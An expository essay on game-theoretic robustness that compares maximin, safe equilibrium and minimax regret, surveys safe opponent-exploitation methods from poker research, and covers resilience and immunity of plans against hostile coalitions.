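An agent can give up a lot by preparing for the worst, as in the Traveler's Dilemma. In this game, an airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name an amount between $2 and $100. If the claims match, the airline pays both in full. Otherwise it pays each traveller the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $2 for the other. Claiming $2 is the maximin strategy and also the only equilibrium. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) reports an experiment in which researchers invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies. Of the 45 who named a single amount, 33 claimed $95 or more and 3 claimed $2. The best entry, $97, averaged $85.09 against the submitted strategies, while $2 averaged $3.92.

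The prisoner's dilemma looks similar but isn't a cost of caution. Say that two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting is the maximin strategy, and mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation. But defecting also pays more against either action, so in a single play a self-interested agent with no fear of its co-agent would defect too. (Repetition changes this, because a player can then reward cooperation.)

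### When everyone is cautious

If every agent plays its maximin strategy, each gets at least its security level, and often more, because none of them is trying to hurt the others. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a symmetric game in which both players do better when both play maximin than they do in equilibrium. The table shows the row player's payoffs when both players are limited to pure strategies.

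| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

In the only pure equilibrium, both players choose y and get 5 each. The cautious choice is z, which guarantees 4, and if both players choose it, they get 6 each. An opponent who expects z will choose x and get 7, but the cautious player then gets 8.

In two-by-two games, mutual maximin never beats every equilibrium for both players. It can once one player has a third action, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this holds across a region of possible payoffs, so small changes to the payoffs do not overturn the result. The reverse ranking, in which equilibrium play beats maximin, is equally robust. Across all symmetric three-by-three games with ranked payoffs, they find that neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better on balance.

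How much an agent gives up by being cautious also depends on a part of the payoffs that doesn't affect anyone's incentives. Suppose that each hunter in the stag hunt receives an extra 5 whenever the other hunts hare. Hunting stag now yields 5 either way, while hunting hare yields 2 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. Stag is still better by 3 if the partner hunts stag and worse by 2 if not, so the equilibria are the same as before. But stag now guarantees 5 and hare only 2, so a maximin agent will hunt stag. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove more generally that, for any equilibrium of a two-player game, adjustments like this one can raise each player's guarantee to its payoff in that equilibrium without changing that payoff. A designer who can compensate agents when their partners fail to cooperate can therefore make cooperation the cautious choice.

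### Is it irrational to plan for pure hostility?

Maximin guards against an opponent whom von Neumann and Morgenstern described as "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) calls this assumption extremely pessimistic outside zero-sum games. In a stag hunt, a hunter whose partner is already after the stag would have to give up 3 units of its own payoff to spoil the hunt. People with aims of their own rarely give up that much to cause harm, so an agent that always plans for it ignores what it knows about how others are likely to act.

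One response is to count only the damage that co-agents would profit from doing. For a given set of strategies, *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) defines each player's minimum as the lowest payoff it could get if another player alone made a profitable deviation. An optimin is a set of strategies for which no alternative raises one player's minimum without lowering another's. When both hunters go after the stag, neither can profit by leaving, so each has a minimum of 5 instead of the maximin 2. The restriction changes nothing in two-player zero-sum games because, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) notes, a deviation there is profitable exactly when it lowers the other player's payoff.

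However, the agent may not know what its co-agents want. A partner who has already eaten, or who is afraid of stags, loses nothing by going after hare, so the agent is no longer guaranteed at least 5. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, points out that an opponent who looks irrational may simply value the outcomes differently, have an imperfect algorithm, or be playing a different equilibrium. The charge of irrationality therefore holds only to the extent that the agent knows its co-agents' motives. Someone dealing with unfamiliar software often can't rule out sabotage the way someone hunting with an old friend can.

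### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried's proposal is to put a number on the doubt. In his safe equilibrium, the co-agent is rational with probability 1 − ε and may do anything at all with probability ε. For an agent facing one co-agent, three conditions must hold together:

1. With probability 1 − ε, the co-agent plays a best response to the agent's strategy.
2. With probability ε, it plays whatever is worst for the agent.
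3. The agent plays a best response to the resulting mixture.

With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with ε = 1 the agent plays maximin. The full definition also lets the co-agent doubt the agent. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) describes a similar, earlier idea by Renou and Schlag, in which opponents follow the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and may play anything otherwise.

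A safe equilibrium always exists. Ganzfried's proof splits each player in a two-player game into a self-interested player and a hostile one, then applies Nash's theorem to the resulting four-player game. Finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method, whereas a maximin strategy can be found by solving a linear program. Unlike maximin, a safe equilibrium also requires the agent to know its co-agents' payoffs. Ganzfried's exact algorithm averaged 0.7 seconds on random two-player games with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes with three players and only 5 actions each. An approximate method based on fictitious play is much faster but less accurate.

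In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag expects 5(1 − ε), which is more than the 2 it would get from hunting hare as long as ε is below 0.6. So a safe equilibrium can support cooperation even when the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner will sabotage the hunt. But it is also a safe equilibrium for both agents to hunt hare, whatever the value of ε, and the definition doesn't favor either equilibrium.

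Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. Always swerving is the maximin strategy and guarantees −1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9, because going straight stops being worthwhile once the other driver goes straight more than a tenth of the time. A hostile driver always goes straight. If the probability ε that the other driver is hostile is below 0.1, a rational driver can go straight less often to keep the overall rate at 0.1, and the agent may keep its equilibrium strategy. If ε is above 0.1, the agent must always swerve. A rational opponent who knows this will go straight every time, so the agent gets −1 against rational and hostile drivers alike.

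He also works through a game in which an agent defends one of three sites. The agent should use its equilibrium strategy for ε up to 0.314, its maximin strategy from 0.569, and a third strategy in between. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the agent can play maximin at every ε, without estimating it, and lose nothing. All three strategies use every action, so at each ε the co-agent's mixture must leave the agent indifferent between its actions, which fixes the agent's expected payoff at −0.96. The maximin strategy guarantees −0.96 against anyone, while the equilibrium strategy's payoff can fall to −3.06 and the third strategy's to −1.77.

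Where ε does matter, it is hard to choose. Ganzfried suggests using prior beliefs and knowledge of the domain, with larger values where lives are at stake. This mixes how likely hostility is with how much the agent minds it. Past behaviour may not help much, since a hostile co-agent has reason to behave well until the stakes are high. A wrong estimate can leave the agent worse off than if it had played safe. For example, a hunter who believes ε is 0.5 expects 2.5 from hunting stag, but if ε is actually 0.8, the hunter averages 1, half the payoff from hunting hare.

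### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another criterion that needs neither a probability nor the co-agents' payoffs. For each thing the co-agents might do, a strategy's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best the agent could have got had it known what they would do. The agent picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Savage and Niehans introduced the rule for single decision-makers around 1950, and Halpern and Pass apply it to games. Regret in repeated play is the same idea, but here the agent chooses only once and makes a separate comparison for each case.

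| Strategy in the stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare | Guaranteed payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Always stag | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag with probability 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The last row is the minimax regret strategy. It guarantees less than hare does, but the agent never falls more than 1.2 short of what it could have had. Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes missed opportunities into account, so if the stag were worth 500, the agent would hunt stag with probability 0.996. In the Traveler's Dilemma, any single claim from $96 to $100 has a maximum regret of $3, compared with $97 for claiming $2. If both travellers restrict themselves to those five claims and apply the rule again, only $97 is left, which was the best entry in the experiment. The rule always selects an action that is at least as good as the others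 in every case, if there is one, so in the prisoner's dilemma the agent defects.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the rule does badly in some games. In one of their coordination games, two players get 10 each if both choose b and 1 each if both choose a. If they differ, the one who chose b gets −10 and the other gets 0. The largest regret is 11 for b and 10 for a, so if both must pick a single action, the rule has them choose a and get 1 each instead of 10.

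Minimax regret has a more serious problem in Chicken for an agent worried about hostility. The strategy is to swerve with probability 0.9, because an agent that always swerves misses a gain of 1 whenever the other driver also swerves. Against a driver who never swerves, this strategy crashes one time in ten and averages −1.9, while always swerving would lose only 1. The rule treats a missed gain as equally bad as an actual loss of the same size, which is reasonable for suitcase claims but much less reasonable when the agent risks a head-on collision.

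## Can an agent adapt to the others without losing its guarantee?

A maximin strategy makes no use of what the agent learns about its co-agents. If an attacker has chosen the same low-value target twenty times in a row, the agent could probably do better by expecting another attack there. The obvious way to use such knowledge is to model the co-agent from its past behaviour and play a best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff if the model is right. Most research on what happens when the model is wrong concerns two-player zero-sum games, especially poker.

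### When the model is wrong

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling found in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007) that best responses are very fragile in practice. For each of seven programs that play two-player limit hold'em, they typically recorded five million hands against an opponent that calls and raises at random. From these hands they estimated how often the program folded, called or raised in each situation, and computed a best response to the estimate. They then played each response against all seven programs and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program.

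Winnings here are in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, the fixed amount that players bet in the first two betting rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. The response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it but lost 701 to A80, another weak program, and 620 to CFR5. CFR5 lost to none of the seven but won only 93 from A60. The six responses designed for other programs all lost to A60.

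Small errors in the model also reduced winnings substantially. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to S1239 won 106 against S1239, while the response to S1399 won only 75 against it.

The same thing happens in the two-site game if we add a third site worth only 0.5. The maximin strategy is still to protect site 1 with probability 3/4 and site 2 with probability 1/4. An attack on the unprotected third site costs the agent 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 it expects to lose from an attack on either of the others. If the agent's model predicts an attack on site 3 every time, the best response is to always protect site 3, which reduces the loss to 0 if the model is right. But if the attacker goes for site 1 instead, the agent loses 3.

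### ε-safe best responses

In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed limiting the agent to ε-safe strategies, those with exploitability of at most ε, and choosing the one that does best against the model. This strategy is called an ε-safe best response. Here ε is the furthest the agent will let its expected payoff in a round fall below the value of the game.

With a budget of 0.25 in the three-site game, the agent's expected loss must be at most 1 whichever site is attacked. The agent must therefore protect site 1 with probability at least 2/3, but it can leave site 2 unprotected and protect site 3 with the remaining probability of 1/3.

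| Probability of protecting sites 1, 2 and 3 | Loss if the model is right | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 (maximin) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 (0.25-safe best response) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2/3, 2/9, 1/9 (coin toss) | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1 (best response) | 0 | 3.00 | 2.25 |

The coin toss in the third row is a simpler compromise. The agent plays the best response one time in nine and maximin otherwise. This has the same worst case as the second row but gains only a third as much when the model is correct, because it puts some of its protection on site 2 for no benefit.

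Johanson and colleagues say McCracken and Bowling's method is infeasible to compute even for moderately large games, and report that nobody had used it beyond rock-paper-scissors. In that game, an agent that risks 0.1 a round can win 0.2 a round from an opponent who always plays rock. In games small enough to write out by sequences of actions, the ε-safe strategies satisfy a set of linear constraints, so linear programming can find the best one. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses these constraints to require a minimum outcome from every strategy the agent plays, including those it plays only to learn about its opponent. Without that requirement, an agent could break its guarantee while gathering data.

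### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues found a way to reach the same strategies in much larger games. They imagine an agent that has studied an old version of a program and now faces a new one. It might guess that the new version will play 75% of hands exactly as before and could do anything in the rest. This is itself a game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is free to play as it likes otherwise. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is a restricted Nash response, and it solves

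maximise over s: p × u(s, model) + (1 − p) × min over t of u(s, t)

This is the maximin problem when p = 0, and it gives a best response to the model when p = 1. To solve it, Johanson and colleagues added a hidden chance event at the start of each hand that decides whether the opponent must follow the model. The agent can't see the result. They ran counterfactual regret minimisation on a simplified version of hold'em with 6.45 × 10⁹ states. Computing each response took less than a day on a single processor.

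They proved that every restricted Nash response with p above 0 is also an ε-safe best response, where ε is its own exploitability. If one weren't, some other strategy would do better against the model and have a worst case at least as good. That strategy would score higher on the formula above, so the original could not have been the solution.

In the three-site game, the solution is the maximin strategy for p below 0.6, the 0.25-safe response for p between 0.6 and about 0.857, and the full best response above that. The agent chooses p rather than ε, and a small change in p can multiply the exploitability by nine. An agent that accepts an exploitability of up to 1 would have to mix the 0.25-safe response with the full best response, or solve for the ε-safe best response directly.

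In poker, the agent's winnings against the model rose steeply with its exploitability and then flattened, so it could become far less exploitable by giving up a small part of those winnings. Johanson and colleagues set p for each of the seven programs so that exploitability in the simplified game was close to 100 millibets a hand, then repeated the tournament in full hold'em.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against CFR5 | Average over all eight |
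|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −45 | 78 |
| CFR5 | 93 | 41 | 0 | 56 |

The loss of 45 was the largest among the seven restricted responses, but three of the seven won less on average than CFR5. The bound of about 100 applies to the simplified game, and nobody computed the true worst case in the full game.

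A later experiment in the same paper tested whether the responses help against unfamiliar opponents. An adaptive program chose among four restricted responses according to how well each had been doing, and a second program did the same with four full best responses. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs not used in training, the program with restricted responses won more than CFR5 did, while the one with full best responses did poorly. Even against the four programs used in training, the second program's average was good only because of its results against one very weak opponent.

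### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single number p applies the same confidence to every part of the model. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed that this can work badly when the model comes from limited observations. The test opponent, a slightly too aggressive program, could lose at most 28 millibets a hand in the simplified game. As p rose, restricted responses kept winning more from the model but began to do markedly worse against the actual program. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable against the program. Hands that the program had played against itself were useless, because it never entered large parts of the game, and the model assumed that it always calls there.

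The data-biased response replaces p with a separate probability for each information set, based on how often the agent has seen the opponent act there. In one version, each observation raises the probability by a tenth of a chosen maximum, which it reaches after ten observations. Where the agent has no observations, the probability is zero and the simulated opponent can choose whatever actions hurt the agent most. The agent therefore prepares for a hostile opponent there and no longer needs to guess how the opponent acts by default.

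This version kept its winnings against the real program even with the maximum set to 1. It gained very little from 100 or 1,000 observed hands, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum was below 1. It also worked with self-play data, though less well than with data from an opponent that never folds. A cruder version that fully trusted the data at any information set after a single observation still overfitted, so the default guesses were only partly responsible for the overfitting.

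Johanson and Bowling give a Bayesian justification for another version. If the agent has n observations at an information set, the opponent follows the model there with probability n/(n + s), as if a hostile opponent could add s invented observations to the n real ones. With s = 1, that probability is 0.5 after one real observation and 0.9 after nine.

### Exploiting an opponent with its own mistakes

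All these methods put some of the agent's guaranteed payoff at risk. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) looks for cases in which the agent can exploit an opponent and still average at least the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible but disproved the conjecture themselves, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

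An agent can adapt without losing its guarantee when it has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent expects more than the value of the game without taking any risk, and the surplus is called a gift. In the three-site game, an attack on site 3 is a gift of 0.25, because the agent expects to lose 0.5 instead of 0.75.

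Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the agent's only equilibrium strategy averages 0 against every opponent, even one that always plays rock. To profit from that opponent, the agent would have to favour paper, and it would then average less than 0 if the opponent switched to scissors.

Where there are gifts, the agent can save them up and spend them. It starts with a budget k of 0. In each round it plays the k-safe best response to its model, observes the opponent's action, and updates the budget:

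new k = k + (the agent's expected payoff against that action) − v

The agent never risks more than k, so k never falls below zero. After T rounds, k equals the agent's total expected payoff minus Tv, so that total must be at least Tv. The model plays no part in the argument and can be completely wrong. Against an attacker who keeps going for site 3, the budget grows quickly:

| Round | Budget k | Probability of protecting site 3 | Expected loss |
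|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker switches to site 1 in round 6, the agent loses 3, which brings its total loss to 4.37. The guarantee allows a loss of 4.5 over six rounds, so it still holds, but an agent that had stayed with the maximin strategy would have lost only 3.25. An opponent can offer small gifts to lure the agent away from that strategy, then take nearly all of them back at once. "Safe" here therefore means that the agent does no worse than the value of the game, though it may do worse than it would have by playing cautiously.

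The agent has to count its expected winnings, not its actual winnings. Suppose the attacker attacks site 1 while the agent is protecting it. The agent loses nothing, but only by luck, because its expected loss was 0.75. If it added 0.75 to its budget, it would take extra risks after good luck without making up for them after bad luck, and a competent attacker could push its average payoff below the value of the game.

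Another version of Ganzfried and Sandholm's strategy plays an equilibrium strategy until the budget covers a full best response. In this example, it would wait for nine gifts and switch in round 10. McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule uses almost the same budget but adds a little free credit each round, such as β/t in round t. This makes exploitation possible even in rock-paper-scissors, but it weakens the guarantee. Starting from no budget, the credit adds up to about 7.5β over 1,000 rounds, so the agent's average can be 0.0075β below the value of the game. The shortfall disappears only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

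In games like poker, the agent sees what the opponent did but not what it would have done with other cards. The algorithm therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as harmfully as possible in every situation the agent didn't see. This can undercount the gifts but never overcounts them.

An agent in a large game also rarely has an exact equilibrium strategy to start from. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy, and report gains over that fixed strategy in simplified forms of poker. The guarantee is therefore no better than the starting strategy's worst case. If that is 0.1 below the value of the game, even an opponent playing a perfect equilibrium will seem to be giving the agent gifts, and the agent may risk and lose them.

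*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines regret minimisation with maximin play. In repeated zero-sum games, its algorithms provably exploit suboptimal opponents with almost no expected risk.

### Adapting in the middle of a game

A restricted Nash response covers the whole game, so the agent has to solve all of it again whenever its model of the opponent changes. Subgame solving would be much faster, but *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that hidden information prevents the agent from treating a subgame in isolation. Exploitation makes this worse, because an opponent who knows where the agent has made itself easier to exploit can steer play towards that part of the game.

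*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes a search method that can move smoothly between the safe strategy and the best response to a model, with an upper limit on exploitability and a lower limit on performance. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) argues that this limit depends on the estimated opponent being close to an equilibrium player, whereas an agent that wants to exploit its opponent is usually looking for one far from equilibrium. Its own method applies the restricted Nash response while searching only a limited number of moves ahead and estimating the value of later positions. An agent with a correct model then gets at least the value of the game, apart from errors in the estimates and in the solving. The parameter p again controls how much the agent risks if the opponent departs from the model.

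*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker standard called "adaptation safety", which requires only that adapting not make the agent more exploitable. Demanding the full value of the game is too strict in a large game, where the agent's original strategy is exploitable anyway. The weaker standard is sensible for a program whose original strategy is strong, but like Jeary and Turrini's version, it doesn't limit how bad that strategy can be.

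### Checking each strategy before playing it

With restricted and data-biased responses, the designer chooses how much to trust the model and only afterwards learns how exploitable the resulting strategy is. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, preprint, July 2026), the designer sets an exploitability budget first, and the agent measures the worst case of each new strategy before playing it. This measurement is a certificate, a computed bound for that particular strategy.

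Their main test game is Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and 288 information sets. The agent starts with a near-equilibrium strategy. At set points during a match of 800 hands, it does the following:

1. It groups similar situations and compares how often the opponent has taken each action with how often an equilibrium player would. It counts a difference as real only if a confidence interval lies more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them, and under the paper's statistical assumptions the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%.
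2. It builds a model from the smallest deviations consistent with the data.
3. It computes a data-biased response to the model for some value of p, starting from the current one.
4. It searches the whole game tree for the opponent's most damaging reply. If the loss is within the budget, it can play the new strategy and try a higher p. If not, it discards the strategy and tries a lower p.

The bound holds against any opponent, including one who knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it, because step 4 doesn't use the model. A bad model can make the agent miss profits or lose money, but the expected loss stays within the budget, apart from a small error because the agent's reference value for the game is approximate. The bound applies per hand, so over a long match it is weaker than the bound from saving up gifts. With a budget of 0.15 chips, the agent could in principle keep losing an average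 of 0.15 chips a hand indefinitely.

Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents. Late in the match, it was winning 0.209 chips a hand more than an equilibrium strategy. This was 6.2 times the gain from a yes-or-no rule (0.034), which tries out a suspected weakness in one hand out of ten and switches to a full best response once the winnings confirm it. The rule was a weak baseline because against many opponents there was never enough evidence to trigger the switch. A data-biased response with p fixed at 0.5 gained 0.193 and also happened to stay within the budget, with a worst case of 0.143. Most of the gain therefore comes from the older method, and the certificate ensures that the agent stays within its budget when the same p turns out to be riskier. With p fixed at 0.7, in a test on six of the opponents, the worst case was 65% over budget.

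An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the equilibrium strategy and the full best response won slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, almost 14 times the budget. An agent that knew every opponent's strategy exactly would have won 1.169.

Li and Huang tested the certificates by running three kinds of adaptive opponent against the agent in Leduc, a larger version of Leduc and a version of Liar's Dice. In all 36,000 hands, the agent's expected loss stayed within the certificate, with a tolerance of 0.005 chips for numerical error. One opponent pretended to have a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent in Leduc, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. The bound holds mathematically for any strategy that passes step 4, so the audit mainly tests the software. The test is loose for Liar's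 Dice, because the tolerance was larger than the biggest certificate in the main comparison, 0.003.

The agent had more trouble finding weaknesses than staying safe. When an opponent's errors were small deviations spread over the whole game, the agent found something to exploit in only 1 of 12 opponents over 800 hands and 7 of 12 over 5,000. In the larger Leduc game, Li and Huang built three opponents with rare but serious blunders, worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter. The agent won nothing extra from them because it seldom reached the situations where they blundered.

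Step 4 also limits the method to games small enough to search completely. The search took 3 milliseconds in Leduc and 22 in Liar's Dice, but the largest of the three games has only 780 information sets. For full-size poker, the agent would need a reliable upper bound on its worst case that doesn't require an exact search, and Li and Huang leave finding one to future work.

### Risk capital for cooperation

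An agent can also use a budget to cooperate with a co-agent it doesn't trust. Suppose two agents can give each other any amount up to 1 in each round, and whatever one gives is worth three times as much to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma with degrees of cooperation. Giving nothing guarantees an agent at least 0 per round. If both give the full amount, each gains 2 per round.

If neither agent will risk anything, nobody gives first and both stay at 0. Suppose instead that each is willing to lose 0.01 in total. Both give 0.01 in the first round and receive 0.03, which they can then give in the second round. Their gifts keep tripling, to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.81, and from the sixth round on they can give the full amount. If one of them keeps the 0.81 and gives nothing back, the other's budget falls to zero and it stops giving, having lost only the 0.01 it was willing to lose.

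*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Risk capital is the amount an agent can lose on cooperation without breaking its guarantee. The example shows why a small stake can be enough, but it depends on even tiny amounts of cooperation being worthwhile. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability above 0.4. Two cautious hunters who each hunt stag one time in a hundred will almost always do so alone, and will lose their stakes before any trust develops. They need larger stakes or a way to agree on when to start.

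### Outside two-player zero-sum games

The budget argument uses only the agent's own payoffs and security level, so it holds in general-sum games and with any number of co-agents, provided the agent starts from a maximin strategy and not just an equilibrium one.

A gift, which leaves the agent with more than its security level, is a mistake by the opponent in a zero-sum game but may be cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The best response to a model of a cooperative partner is to defect, which is safe by the definitions above but may end the cooperation. These methods assume the co-agent will keep behaving as modeled and don't account for how it might react.

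The theorem about restricted Nash responses needs a small correction for general-sum games. Its proof assumes that the simulated opponent minimises the agent's payoff when it is free to choose. In a general-sum game, an opponent that pursues its own payoff may not do this, so the result need not be an ε-safe best response. The theorem holds if the free part of the opponent minimises the agent's payoff instead. This corrected version is similar to Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, except that in a safe equilibrium the co-agent responds rationally with the given probability instead of following a fixed model.

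Li and Huang's check also carries over in principle, because the agent can search for the worst combination of actions by all its co-agents. Jeary and Turrini suggest using the worst case of the agent's starting strategy in the same way for games with several players, where there is no agreement on which strategy is optimal. That worst case is hard to compute when the co-agents have different private information. Treating them as a single opponent who knows everything any of them knows gives a valid bound, but it may be far too pessimistic.

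## What if there are many other agents and only some are hostile?

An agent's security level is calculated as if a single opponent controlled all of its co-agents. This can be too pessimistic when there are several co-agents, because most of them may not be hostile. A limit on the number of hostile agents can raise the guarantee a great deal. The co-agents may also be unable to coordinate, but that does not raise the guarantee.

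### Opponents with and without a shared coin

Suppose an agent and two opponents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The agent loses 1 if both opponents match its choice, and otherwise loses nothing.

Opponents who share a coin flip can both choose 0 on heads and 1 on tails. The agent then loses 1/2 on average whatever it does. It can guarantee an average loss of no more than 1/2 by tossing its own coin, so its security level is −1/2.

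If the opponents randomise independently, choosing 1 with probabilities a and b, the agent's expected loss is ab if it chooses 1 and (1 − a)(1 − b) if it chooses 0. The product of these losses is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is at most 1/4. An agent that knows a and b can therefore keep its expected loss to at most 1/4. If each opponent tosses a fair coin, the agent's expected loss is exactly 1/4 whichever number it chooses.

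An agent that doesn't know a and b can't rely on this. If both opponents always choose 1, an agent that tosses a coin loses 1/2, and one that favours 1 loses more. The opponents can do this through luck or some knowledge of the agent's habits, without a shared coin, so the agent's guarantee is −1/2 against independent opponents too. By the minimax theorem, committing first is as good as replying when there is a single opponent, but against two independent opponents the agent gets −1/2 if it commits first and −1/4 if it replies.

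Repeated play can narrow the gap. If each opponent randomizes independently, with fixed probabilities, an agent with low regret will learn which number is safer and average at least about −1/4. If the opponents have secretly agreed on a long list of random moves, the agent is back to −1/2, because the list affects it just as a shared coin would.

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a coordinated team facing one adversary can get up to m^(n−2) times as much as an uncoordinated one, where n is the number of players including the adversary, each player has m actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The example reaches this limit, since the coordinated team gets 1/2, twice the uncoordinated team's 1/4. With three opponents and four numbers to choose from, the agent would lose 1/4 a round to a coordinated team and only 1/64 to an uncoordinated one.

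### Why independent opponents are hard to analyse

The guarantee is easy to compute, using the same method as for one opponent. The agent writes a payoff table with one column for each joint choice of its opponents, then solves the usual linear program. The table does grow quickly, since ten opponents with four actions each have about a million joint choices.

Working out how far independent opponents can lower the agent's payoff is much harder. The probability of each combination of their actions is a product of unknown probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. Basilico and colleagues note that the exact answer can involve irrational probabilities even with two opponents. One method that tries combinations of simple strategies would need more than 2⁸⁷ steps for two opponents with ten actions each, and its answer could still be off by 0.1.

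*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that with three players even a close approximation is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof starts from map colouring, the problem of deciding whether n points, some joined by lines, can each be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It turns any such diagram into a game. Each opponent names a point and a colour for it, and the agent picks one of the opponents and guesses which point that opponent named. The agent wins 1 if the guess is right, or if the opponents give one point two colours or two joined points the same colour.

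If a valid colouring exists, the opponents can agree on it in advance and then each name a random point. Their answers never clash, so the agent can only guess, and wins with probability 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, their answers must sometimes clash, and the agent can win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). With four points, the agent's chance of winning is 0.25 in the first case and at least about 0.271 in the second. Anyone who could calculate the agent's level precisely enough could therefore tell whether the diagram has a valid colouring.

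If the opponents shared a source of randomness, the game would be trivial. They could always name the same random point in the same colour, so they would never clash and would hold the agent to 1/n for any diagram. The game is difficult only because the opponents must avoid clashes without communicating.

Borgs and colleagues studied this level because players in a repeated game can threaten to hold a deviator to it. They showed that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is, in general, as hard as finding one of a single-round game with one fewer player. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, replied that approximate equilibria become computable if the players have limited computing power and can use public-key encryption. Encryption lets the punishing players share random choices that the deviator can't read, so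 they can coordinate as if they were a single player. An agent whose opponents can exchange private messages should assume that they can coordinate in this way too.

### Resilience and immunity

An agent with a hundred co-agents rarely has reason to fear all of them. It may be able to assume that all but a few will follow an agreed plan, which gives each agent a strategy. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) combines two properties of such plans. A plan is t-immune if departures of any kind by up to t agents leave nobody who follows the plan worse off. It is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can make any of its members better off by departing from it.

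A plan is resilient if selfish agents can't gain by deviating from it together, and immune if agents who deviate can't hurt those who follow it. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient but need not be immune. In one of Halpern's examples, every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In every other case, all get 0. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It isn't 2-resilient, because two players who switch together both gain. It also isn't 1-immune, because a single player who switches by mistake reduces everyone else's payoff to 0.

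A plan can also have one property without the other. Staying at Halpern's bargaining table is resilient to coalitions of any size, because nobody gains by leaving, but it isn't 1-immune. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is 1-immune, because if one player departs from the plan and cooperates, the other gains. It isn't 2-resilient, because both players would be better off if they cooperated.

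Abraham and colleagues don't consider a plan resilient if a coalition can depart from it in a way that benefits even one member. This strict standard makes sense because one person may have hijacked several machines in a network, or may be threatening or bribing the other members. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds that a plan shouldn't count as resilient if it holds only when coalition members can't talk to each other.

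A (k, t)-robust plan combines the two properties. In the 2006 definition, the k selfish agents must gain nothing by deviating, even while t others misbehave. Kfir Eliaz proposed a related requirement in 2002, that each player's strategy remain a best response no matter what a limited number of faulty players do.

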